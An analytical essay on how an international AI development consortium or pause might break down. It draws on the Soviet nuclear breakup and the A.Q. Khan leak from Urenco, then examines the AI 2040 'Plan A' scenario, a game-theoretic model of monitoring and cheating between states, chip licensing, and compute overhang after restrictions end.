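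Model weights and training code also differ from uranium because they can be copied. The IAEA normally checks highly enriched uranium every month, and a count would reveal a missing canister. If a consortium's engineer sends home a copy of its model weights or training code, the originals are still there, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Rivals could destroy the country's data centres, as Israel and the United States destroyed Iran's enrichment plants, but the copy would fit on a few disks and could run on any suitable chips that survived, including chips in another country.

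## Collapse and spread: the Soviet break-up and the leak from Urenco

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia and three other new countries. Within five years, those three had sent every known weapon to Russia. In 1975, a metallurgist had gone home to Pakistan with designs he had taken from a supplier to Urenco, a European uranium consortium. Urenco survived, but nobody could take back the designs, which later turned up in Iran and Libya. If an AI consortium broke up in dispute, someone could collect the hardware it left behind but not the information.

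### What the Soviet Union left behind

The Soviet Union had about 35,000 nuclear weapons at thousands of sites, as Allison recounts in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower’s Nuclear Arsenal?* (2012). He worked on the problem as an assistant secretary of defense in the Clinton administration. At least 22,000 of the weapons were tactical, meaning small, short-range arms for the battlefield, and some would have fitted into a duffel bag. Of these tactical weapons, 14,000 were outside Russia.

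Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also had strategic warheads, the larger kind meant for distant targets. Allison puts the number at 3,200, while the figure is 3,429 in a CIA list reproduced in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). The three countries suddenly had the third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals in the world, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *With Courage and Persistence*.

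Harvard Magazine's *Russia’s “Loose Nukes”* (2000) estimated that there was also enough bomb material not yet in weapons to make about 70,000 more. Soviet security had relied on the secret police and on isolating nuclear workers, so once the police state had gone, many sites were left with little protection. In July 1993 the atomic energy minister told President Yeltsin that the two main weapons laboratories had not paid that month's salaries.

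Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, said on television in December 1991 that if the Soviet authorities kept control of 99 percent of 25,000 weapons, they would still lose 250.

### How the weapons went back

The Russian military withdrew the tactical weapons first. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its tactical weapons from around the world, and he challenged Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev agreed a week later, and Yeltsin renewed the pledge in January 1992. None of these commitments was legally binding, but the Russian military moved all 14,000 weapons back to Russia by truck, train and aircraft in about a year.

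The strategic warheads took longer, mainly because of Ukraine, which had around 1,800 nuclear warheads and feared Russia. Some prominent Americans, including the political scientist John Mearsheimer, thought it should keep them. Moscow held the launch codes, but Ukraine's president made the officers on his territory swear loyalty to Ukraine, and Ukrainian engineers had developed many of the systems. Yeltsin told American officials that Russia was considering disabling the missiles by swapping a small part during routine maintenance. Allison warned Ukrainian officials that if he were advising the Russian general staff, he would recommend an attack before Ukraine gained control.

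Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised in the 1992 Lisbon Protocol to join the NPT, according to the American nuclear security nonprofit NTI. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and economic help. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum that December. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996, according to the US Department of War's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts*.

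Russia has since invaded Ukraine, in 2014 and again in 2022. If other states ask a country to hand over its part of a dissolving AI project, its leaders will know that those assurances did not protect Ukraine.

The United States helped pay for the process. A law that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attached to a defense bill in December 1991 let the Pentagon spend $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. By 1997 Congress had allocated $1.6 billion, according to *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations* (1997). The United States also removed 600 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 (NTI, 2012). That was enough for more than twenty bombs by the IAEA's standard measure.

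Science centres with American and other foreign funding paid weapons researchers to do peaceful work, so that the researchers would not need to sell their expertise abroad. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the centres had helped provide civilian opportunities for 58,000 of them.

### What leaked, and whether luck prevented worse

No former Soviet nuclear weapon has turned up outside Russian control. In 1997 General Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, claimed that more than a hundred suitcase-sized bombs were missing. The New York Review of Books reported that Russian officials denied it at once. Lebed's claims later proved untrue, according to the History News Network piece *Graham Allison*.

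Some material did leak. In 1993 a Russian naval officer stole four kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about a sixth of the amount the IAEA assumes is needed for a first bomb. The investigator said potatoes would have been harder to steal. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, because the inventories were never accurate enough to reveal missing material.

The National Security Archive gives the Nunn-Lugar program much of the credit for the outcome, and Russia Matters (2021) credits it with securing the tactical weapons. That is doubtful for the tactical weapons, because Russia took most of them home during 1992, when, by Allison's account, legal restrictions and bureaucracy were still holding the program back. Money may not have decided Ukraine's choice either. When Allison asked Konstantin Morozov, Ukraine's defense minister at the time, for the three main reasons Ukraine gave up the weapons,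 he named the unpredictable consequences of seizing control, the lack of technical preparation and the NPT.

Luck alone can't explain why no finished weapon is known to have gone missing. If each of the 22,000 tactical weapons had an independent 1 percent chance of being lost, as Cheney's calculation assumed, the chance of losing none would have been practically zero. The guards were much more reliable than he assumed, and Allison himself stresses their professionalism and patriotism. Luck still played a part, because losses would not have been independent, and one corrupt commander could have sold a dozen bombs.

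Luck played a larger part with loose nuclear material. Allison writes that after thirteen years of American help, the work of securing it was only half done, and enough uranium and plutonium for 44,000 weapons was still vulnerable to theft. There is no evidence that anyone made a bomb from it. Perhaps few groups tried, or those who could steal the material never met those who could use it. Outside money probably did the most good in securing this material and helping the unpaid scientists, because both dangers lasted long enough for a slow program to reduce them.

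### The leak from Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in 1971 to develop centrifuges and enrich uranium for power stations. By 2012 it had nearly 30 percent of the world market (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*). Its centrifuges could also make material for bombs, so the three governments agreed on common secrecy rules and set up a joint committee to supervise the work.

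In 1972 a Dutch subcontractor called FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. He spent a short time at Urenco's Almelo plant as a translator and returned to Pakistan in 1975. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, later told Parliament that citizens of other countries could see confidential information only with the joint committee's consent (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch had never asked for that consent in Khan's case, and they had not told the committee that he had left. Lamont thought the rules were adequate in principle, but each country enforced them on its own territory.

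A secret Dutch report from July 1979, which the broadcast programme Argos (2004) obtained, concluded that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges. He may also have seen drawings of the newest model. Pakistan began with one Urenco design and had replaced it with a better one by about 1985, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006). Khan also knew which companies sold the parts. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who had called the debate, thought this knowledge was possibly the most important thing Khan took, because Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself.

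| Year | Event | Years after Khan left |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Britain restricts exports of an electrical part that centrifuges need | 3 |
| 1979 | The Dutch report on the affair to their partners, who had read about it in the press | 4 |
| 1984 | Khan offers centrifuges to Libya, which declines | 9 |
| 1989–91 | Libya negotiates again and agrees to buy | 14–16 |
| 2003 | Iran admits receiving centrifuge drawings, and Libya gives up its program | 28 |
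| 2004 | Khan confesses | 29 |
| 2008 | The IAEA still can't identify all the customers | 33 |

Libya turned Khan down in 1984 because it thought it lacked the scientists and industry it needed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Iran admitted to inspectors that middlemen, some of them Pakistani, had supplied drawings and components, as the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported. The old centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep were descended from those designs. Khan confessed to selling technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993, according to the Dutch nuclear history site Kernenergie in Nederland. But SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that his network was supplying Libya until 2003.

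By then the network also had plans for nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors found that Libya had received some around 2001 or 2002. In a 2008 report quoted by The Independent, the agency warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form. Officials had found blueprints for at least two types of weapon on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. Even if investigators seized the computers, they could not know how many copies already existed.

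The governments have since turned Urenco's plants into what Hibbs and Rengifo call "black boxes". A separate company owns the centrifuge technology, and even the firms that run the plants can't see how the machines work. An AI consortium could similarly let members use its models without access to the weights. The leak would still worry the consortium's designers, because a single employee of a subcontractor was able to cause it when Urenco was neither failing nor close to an end date.

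### What members could recover after a break-up

Members could find the data centres and count the chips, and anyone who still controlled chip production could refuse to replace worn-out chips. Scher and colleagues also suggest building chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries. If a member left in a quarrel, the others could stop approving its chips.

Members would have to agree on such measures early. Even for nuclear technology, no binding rule requires a country that leaves the NPT to return what it has bought. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, notes that in 2009 the Security Council only "encouraged" suppliers to arrange for such returns.

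Members could not reliably recover the weights, because a government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. When the last warhead left Ukraine, by contrast, everyone could check that none remained.

| | Soviet warheads | Centrifuge designs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder copy them? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What else does a new holder need? | Launch codes and maintenance | Factories and special parts | Chips, and a key if the weights are encrypted |
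| How long do they stay useful? | About 12 years without replacement | Decades | Until much better models exist |

In Ukraine, it helped that the warheads were ageing. A Russian assessment from 1994 put their permitted life at twelve years and predicted that Ukraine would soon be asking Russia to take them. Model weights don't decay, and they lose value only as other developers overtake them. If the break-up started a race, a leaked model would soon be ordinary. If the remaining members instead stopped development for safety, the leaked model would stay near the frontier for years, which would give those members more reason to abandon their halt.

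The need for hardware would give some protection. Libya had to wait years for centrifuges because it couldn't build them, and a country without advanced chips could do little with a frontier model. But most former members would already have chips.

Methods in people's heads would be as hard to recover as weights. Scher and colleagues quote an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. That is far fewer than the 58,000 people the science centres reached, so a group of rich states could afford to pay everyone in the smaller group to do something harmless. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a version of the same draft treaty and would also have members monitor the jobs and whereabouts of former AI researchers. After a hostile break-up, though, there might be no common body left to pay or monitor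 these people.

The patriotism of many Soviet guards and scientists kept the weapons in Russian hands. But loyalty to a country could also cause leaks, as it did when Khan took Urenco's designs home to Pakistan. A consortium's engineers would come from many countries, and after a bitter break-up, a patriotic engineer would take everything he remembered back to his own government.

### One suspected dash

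The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, described in November 2025 how a single state could cause an agreement to collapse. If a state thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it, it may "dash for the finish line". Other states that find out will probably try to sabotage the project. But if they have their own computing hardware and aren't sure sabotage will work, they may drop the agreement and join the race.

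The second response is more likely in a consortium than under a halt, because the members would have chips, trained staff and perhaps copies of the latest model.

A false suspicion that a state is making a dash could also start this process. Suppose that one member in fifty makes a dash in a given year, and that intelligence services notice 90 percent of real attempts but also wrongly suspect 10 percent of innocent members. Only about 16 percent of suspected members would then be guilty. If another state sabotaged an innocent member's data centre, that member would have a good reason to leave.

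Whether others follow the first state out can depend on very small differences between them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this for crowds in 1978. Suppose a consortium has nine members. The first leaves whatever happens, the second leaves if one other has gone, the third if two have gone, and so on. All nine then leave. If the second member instead waits until two others have gone, only the first leaves, even though nothing else has changed. Reassuring the most nervous of the remaining members might therefore matter more than punishing the one that left.

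The main nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging. No other member has followed North Korea out of the NPT since it announced its withdrawal in 2003. Ford says officials at treaty conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk because the members could not agree on whether it had left. He finds this dispiriting, but the vagueness may help prevent further withdrawals by giving nervous members less of an example to follow. Petrovics (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, fears that the calm may not last and that an arms race among three superpowers could push other states to arm themselves, region by region.

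### Slow losses and sudden break-ups

If members left an AI consortium one at a time, the rest could change the encryption keys, move chips and tighten export controls after each departure. The MIRI team points out that every country outside the consortium would be expensive to monitor and could attract researchers. Members might secretly move forbidden work to those countries. The greater danger is that a slow leak can go unnoticed, as it did at Urenco, until the technology has passed through several countries.

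Everyone would notice a sudden break-up. The Soviet collapse frightened the American and Russian governments into acting quickly, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had not built the nuclear weapons they inherited, so, as Allison notes, they had no established organisations with an interest in keeping them. Members of an AI consortium that was about to expire, by contrast, might have spent years preparing national programs, and might have ministries and companies that wanted to use them.

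There would also be less time to act. Russia needed about a year to bring home the tactical weapons, and the strategic ones took until 1996. A former member with usable weights and its own data centre could start work on the day of the break-up.

In the 1990s the clean-up also had a rich outsider to pay for it, and the American and Russian governments agreed that Russia should be the only heir. A consortium of the leading AI powers would have no richer country outside it. Its largest member would be the obvious heir, but the others might have left because they didn't trust it with the models. The members would probably have to decide, while still on good terms, who would keep the models and who would pay for the clean-up.

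## AI 2040: Plan A, a proposed pause with a restart date

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a fictional scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The proposal has a planned end, and it also settles in advance what would happen to the hardware if the agreement broke down.

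In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) has since modelled a similar pause. Gan finds that the pause becomes harder to enforce over time because both countries keep adding chips. Even so, the last few months before a scheduled restart may be safer than the year before them.

### The deal and its end date

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions and that other governments behave as they normally would, including by cheating when it benefits them. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

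All new training stops while the governments negotiate. When it resumes, both countries follow the same limit on capability, which they raise over time. Existing companies, such as OpenAI and Alibaba, still train their own models, but they must publish their algorithms under a rule called Total Research Transparency. They keep the model weights private because a secret project could build on them. During the pause, researchers use the expert-level systems to work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue what people want.

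The AI Futures Project also considered a complete halt of unspecified length, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its reasons for preferring a restart. It thinks even a well-run halt would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so", and it would rather have development resume under good conditions than in a chaotic race. The planners therefore chose an early end date because they expected a collapse, whereas the usual worry is that a known end date will cause one.

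The 2040 date is not firm. Astral Codex Ten writes that it was chosen partly to suit the story, and that if AI systems judged that a safe route to superintelligence would take until 2100, governments should wait. Before the restart, governments would also give well-aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader could wreck the arrangement. If that worked, governments would have little reason to turn on each other as the pause ended. But a leader who distrusted the plan and expected to lose control of such matters in 2040 would have a reason to act in 2039.

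### Secret projects

Plan A assumes that China hides the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that China would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. Counting from 2029, that would be about 2040 or a little later, which is another reason not to pause for much longer.

A secret project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent. Its team members disagreed about this part of the analysis, and *Additional research for Plan A* says they remain substantially uncertain. A reader of the project's blog objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. That may well be true, but a country that gained this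 way would also want the deal to continue.

In the scenario, cheating gets harder as the restart approaches, because lie detectors become reliable in the late 2030s. Officials could then prove that they were complying, and those who refused would need an excuse. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, gives about a 70 percent chance that lie detection will be good enough in time.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

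To make a collapse less dangerous, the two countries build their new data centres where the rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they could. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, adds the option of kill switches that the rival controls.

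This removes much of the reward for leaving, because a state that left would immediately lose most of its newer computing power. The owner also gives up less than in MacAskill's version, in which founders destroy their own chips, because in Plan A the owner is about to lose them anyway. However, a planned restart leaves all the chips running, which creates a separate danger of sudden progress.

### Several developers instead of one

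The scenario's member governments, which it calls "the Consortium", each regulate their own companies rather than run a joint project. Every member can check what the other members' companies are doing. The restriction that ends in 2040 is therefore a shared limit on frontier AI development, not one institution's exclusive right to it.

Members would therefore have less to fight over. They would not need to divide the models or the staff, because the companies would already have them, and no partner could be left with as little as Britain was in 1946. But for the same reason, every major member could break out at any time without first building a national program. The companies would also profit from lifting the ceiling. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose the deal from the start, and they would presumably press for an early restart too.

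Total Research Transparency removes one motive for racing, since a company gains little from a better algorithm that it has to publish. But it also helps the follower keep up with the leader, and in Gan's model, agreements between close rivals are harder to maintain.

### How long a cheat needs to catch up

Gan considers a leader and a follower six months behind. Their planned 36-month pause starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is earlier than the pause in Plan A starts.

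The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion of ideas from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a* and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap *G* each month, catching up takes ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. If the follower initially gets about four times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead.

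The AI Futures Project judged that such a follower would need about 12 months to close a six-month lead. Gan uses that figure to calculate that diffusion must supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, and Plan A would allow a similar rate, since it lets chip production grow fourfold a year. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles once a year. A follower that starts cheating after a year has the same gap to close, but its own research is twice as fast. Diffusion does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, to 8.61 months. For a follower that starts after two years, it is 5.74 months.

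### The four payoffs

At each review of the agreement, both governments choose to pause or to advance in secret. The table lists their payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates these numbers from assumptions about value and risk. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90 percent chance of surviving with half of the control, so its payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A government that breaks out successfully gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. In an open race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8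 = 1.0, and a government that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and both countries advance. Monitoring changes the result if it satisfies two conditions.

Monitoring must first deter a breakout. If inspectors catch a cheating country before it catches up, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give the other country only 0.6. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. Pausing, with a payoff of 2.5, is at least as good as cheating if the chance of escaping detection is no more than (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough.

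Suppose monitoring would produce an average of *m* findings a month against a cheat, and the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance of escaping is then e^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), which is 0.383. If *w* is 12, *m* must be at least 0.0319, or about one finding every 31 months.

Both countries must also prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing before that loss, so they will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month.

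The critical window is 6.89 months (0.383 divided by 0.0556). If a cheater could catch up faster than that, the burden of effective monitoring would outweigh the benefit of cooperation. Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
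| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would consider the monitoring worthwhile. Even before then, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would miss 68 percent of breakouts. It deters them by making the chance of success too low to justify the risk, so it offers little protection against a leader who overestimates that chance. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, because each country does best to race if it expects the other to.

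### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

Gan suggests requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. In the simulations with a three-year pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. If the 10 percent risk in the game falls by the same proportion, cooperation is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so they can manage with a shorter window.

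| Version | Critical window (months) | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.89 | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 | 12.0 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 12.0 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.79 | 12.0 | Never |
| Follower with equal compute | 6.89 | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal compute, half the cost | 3.45 | 4.4 | About month 5 |

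A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. It relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example, more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula for this case.

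If the two countries are equal in capability as well, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement can start if six months of progress at the initial speed is enough, but cooperation holds until month 12.4 if it takes twelve.

Plan A would bring its members closer to this case, because they would raise their ceilings together and share their algorithms. But its monitoring might be cheap. The AI Futures Project thinks the equipment would add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, though this estimate excludes what governments might lose by exposing secrets to inspectors.

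### The last months before the restart

With monitoring at half the cost, Gan's calculation stops at month 31.8, but cooperation does not break down then. The pause has 4.2 months left at that point, which is how long a cheat would need to catch up, so anyone who began later could not overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule. A breakout gains at most the time left before the restart, so in this model it can become less dangerous near the end of the pause.

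In the original example, the dangerous period therefore runs from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Monitoring is a sufficient deterrent before this period, and a breakout after it comes too late. This suggests keeping the pause short. A pause of about 26 months (18.9 plus 6.89) would have no dangerous period, and matched safety research would extend that to about 31 months. Applying Gan's equations to a five-year pause like Plan A's gives a dangerous period of more than three years. By the fifth year a cheat could catch up so quickly that a breakout would come too late only in the last month or so.

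In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains as much by cheating in the last round as in the first. A secret AI program, however, needs time to produce anything, so a state gains less by starting one shortly before the pause ends.

How much protection this gives depends on what counts as success. A follower that cheats for the last three months may not overtake the leader, but it will be closer behind when the next stage begins. Evenly matched states have more to gain from a late breakout, because by then they have many more chips. If a lead worth twelve months of initial progress were decisive, a breakout between equals would remain dangerous until about 2.3 months before the restart.

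### What the model leaves out

Gan looks at one review of the agreement at a time. In the model, governments cannot renegotiate the pause, extend it or choose how many chips to buy. The model therefore leaves out lawful preparation for the restart, which seems the most likely behaviour. Preparation would probably shorten the agreement. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would hold only until month 10.9. If a treaty froze the number of chips, only better methods could shorten the catch-up time.

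The model also leaves out most ways the pause could end. The payoff table applies only if a cheat has time to catch up before the restart, so it doesn't show the value of a small gain made late in the pause. It also doesn't cover a member that leaves openly or refuses to let the others restart. In the model, inspectors' findings are always true and public, whereas real governments would have to act on doubtful intelligence.

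Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The results are sensitive to these inputs. In the simulations behind the model, a race from the start carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, twice the figure used in the game. At that risk, a leader that caught a rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to race is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

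The most important assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. In this example, breaking out is worth attempting only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack or extract concessions. I therefore put little weight on the exact months. I find the shrinking response window more convincing because it appears in every version that has a window.

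### Chips that need permission to run

In Gan's game, the only response to cheating is to start racing again. Chip locks like those Scher and colleagues suggest could provide a less dangerous response. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that being able to enforce rules through chips that need a licence would make each side more confident that the other was complying.

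Such an agreement could be stable because members could withhold licences as soon as they detected a breach. In Gan's model, a one-month delay in responding shortens cooperation from 18.9 months to 14.8. Stopping the cheat's chips would also punish it more harshly than a race would. If a cheat that was caught ended up with nothing instead of 1.0, a 22 percent chance of detection would deter it, compared with 32 percent in the original example.

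But someone still has to detect the breach, and a chip with a month's licence could run for the rest of that month. Older chips without locks, including any a government had hidden, would be unaffected. At the restart, somebody must issue unrestricted licences or remove the locks, and whoever controls that step could delay its rivals. A government that foresaw this might spend the last years of the pause building chips that don't need licences.

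### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for giving governments detailed ways to monitor and ruin each other but no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a bargain. The essay expresses doubt that states would give a rival power over so much of their economies on those terms.

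In a later exchange, the same critic pointed out that a country might trigger the destruction of chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as believing that its rival's economy depended on them more. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear warning signal, because radar can detect missiles, while experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation.

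In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspections cannot give either state a reason to remain in the agreement as technology and relative power change. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Gan's second condition supports Friedman's main point, because once a country expects to gain too little from cooperation, better evidence that its rival is complying will not keep it in the agreement.

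The AI Futures Project expects China to sign because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. That reason would disappear if China caught up during the pause, although the United States might then value the deal more. The project's members put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

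The missing procedure would matter most at the restart. Governments are supposed to resume development once they are confident that AI is aligned, but they may become confident at different times. If China were satisfied in 2039 and the United States wanted five more years, Plan A would leave them to bargain, with each able to ruin the other's data centres.

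## The jump in capability when limits are lifted

Even if every member kept to the agreement until it expired, AI capabilities could jump suddenly afterward. A ban on large training runs limits the models developers build, but developers may still acquire what they need to build better ones. Researchers call the gap between the models that exist and those developers could build an overhang. If the limits end all at once, developers could close this gap quickly, perhaps making several years of progress within a few months.

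### What builds up

*Chips* accumulate because companies go on buying them to serve customers. When the ban ends, the owners can turn the same chips to training.

Methods improve because researchers can learn a lot from small models. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, even if a government stopped all frontier training, engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

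*Unreleased models* are a problem only with a consortium, which continues training while everyone else has stopped. If it keeps its newest model to itself, the models available outside fall further behind each year, and releasing the new one closes that gap in a day. Plenty of chips would already be available to run it. *Hardware overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, uses the term for a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful systems when the software arrives. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI needed about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4 but only about eight to run it. At eight chips per copy, a country with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies on the first day.

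| | Chips outside the project | Methods outside the project | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium | Grow in member states | Grow through training runs below 10^24 operations | Grow |
| MacAskill's consortium | Grow, with no limit on ownership | Grow through training runs below 10^27 operations | Grow |
| Scher and colleagues' halt | Can grow, but large clusters stay in monitored facilities | Grow slowly, because of a ban on research | None above the limit |
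| Plan A | Grow about fourfold a year | Grow, and companies publish them | None above the shared limit |

A consortium does worse than a halt on this count. It can give outsiders access to its models without sharing the weights, as MacAskill proposes. That would make the models less surprising to the public, but states would still gain a great deal on the day they got the weights.

### A thousandfold in five years

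*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute developers use to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the stock of chips outside a consortium grew at that rate during a five-year exclusive phase, it would double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. A country that started with 100,000 H100 chips would need 290 days to perform 10^27 operations at the beginning of the phase and about seven hours at the end.

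A cap on chip production changes this greatly. When total computing power doubles every six months, factories are adding to it at a rate of about 1.4 times the existing stock per year. If an agreement froze output at that level, the stock would grow by the same amount each year and reach about eight times its original size after five years. A cap on the number of chips would be looser, because each chip could still get faster, and the table assumes that speed doubles every two years. The last column also includes a 243-fold gain from better methods over five years, which follows from the estimate Scher and colleagues cite.

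| Limit on chip production | Computing power after five years | Time for 10^27 operations, starting from 100,000 H100s | Growth including better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 times | 7 hours | 249,000 times |
| Fixed number of chips a year | 20 times | 15 days | 4,800 times |
| Fixed computing power a year | 8 times | 37 days | 1,900 times |
| Replacements only | No growth | 290 days | 243 times |

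The thousandfold figure is probably too high for chips alone, since part of the past growth came from developers spending more on each training run. Methods would probably also improve more slowly if nobody outside the monopoly could test them at full size. But a cap on chips doesn't stop methods from improving, so even the strictest cap leaves some overhang.

### A late start on the same path

Gan's paper models one developer's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. As in Gan's model of a pause, research speed rises with the square root of compute, but here it also rises as the developer's own AI improves and helps with the research.

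At full speed, the developer gives half of its compute to making models more capable. If it waits a year to start, its compute will have quadrupled, so an eighth of the new total will equal half of the old one. Because compute keeps growing at the same rate, the developer can then use an eighth of its compute to match, month for month and a year late, the progress it would have made without waiting. Each six months of waiting halves the share it needs.

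Gan suggests spending the rest on safety research. An unconstrained developer might instead keep giving half to capability research and make the same progress much faster. The table applies Gan's equations to both choices.

| Length of the wait | Compute at the restart | Share needed to repeat the old pace | Time to expert-beating AI if half goes to capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 50% | 18 months |
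| 1 year | 4 times | 12.5% | 11 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 3.1% | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 0.8% | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 0.05% | 1 month |

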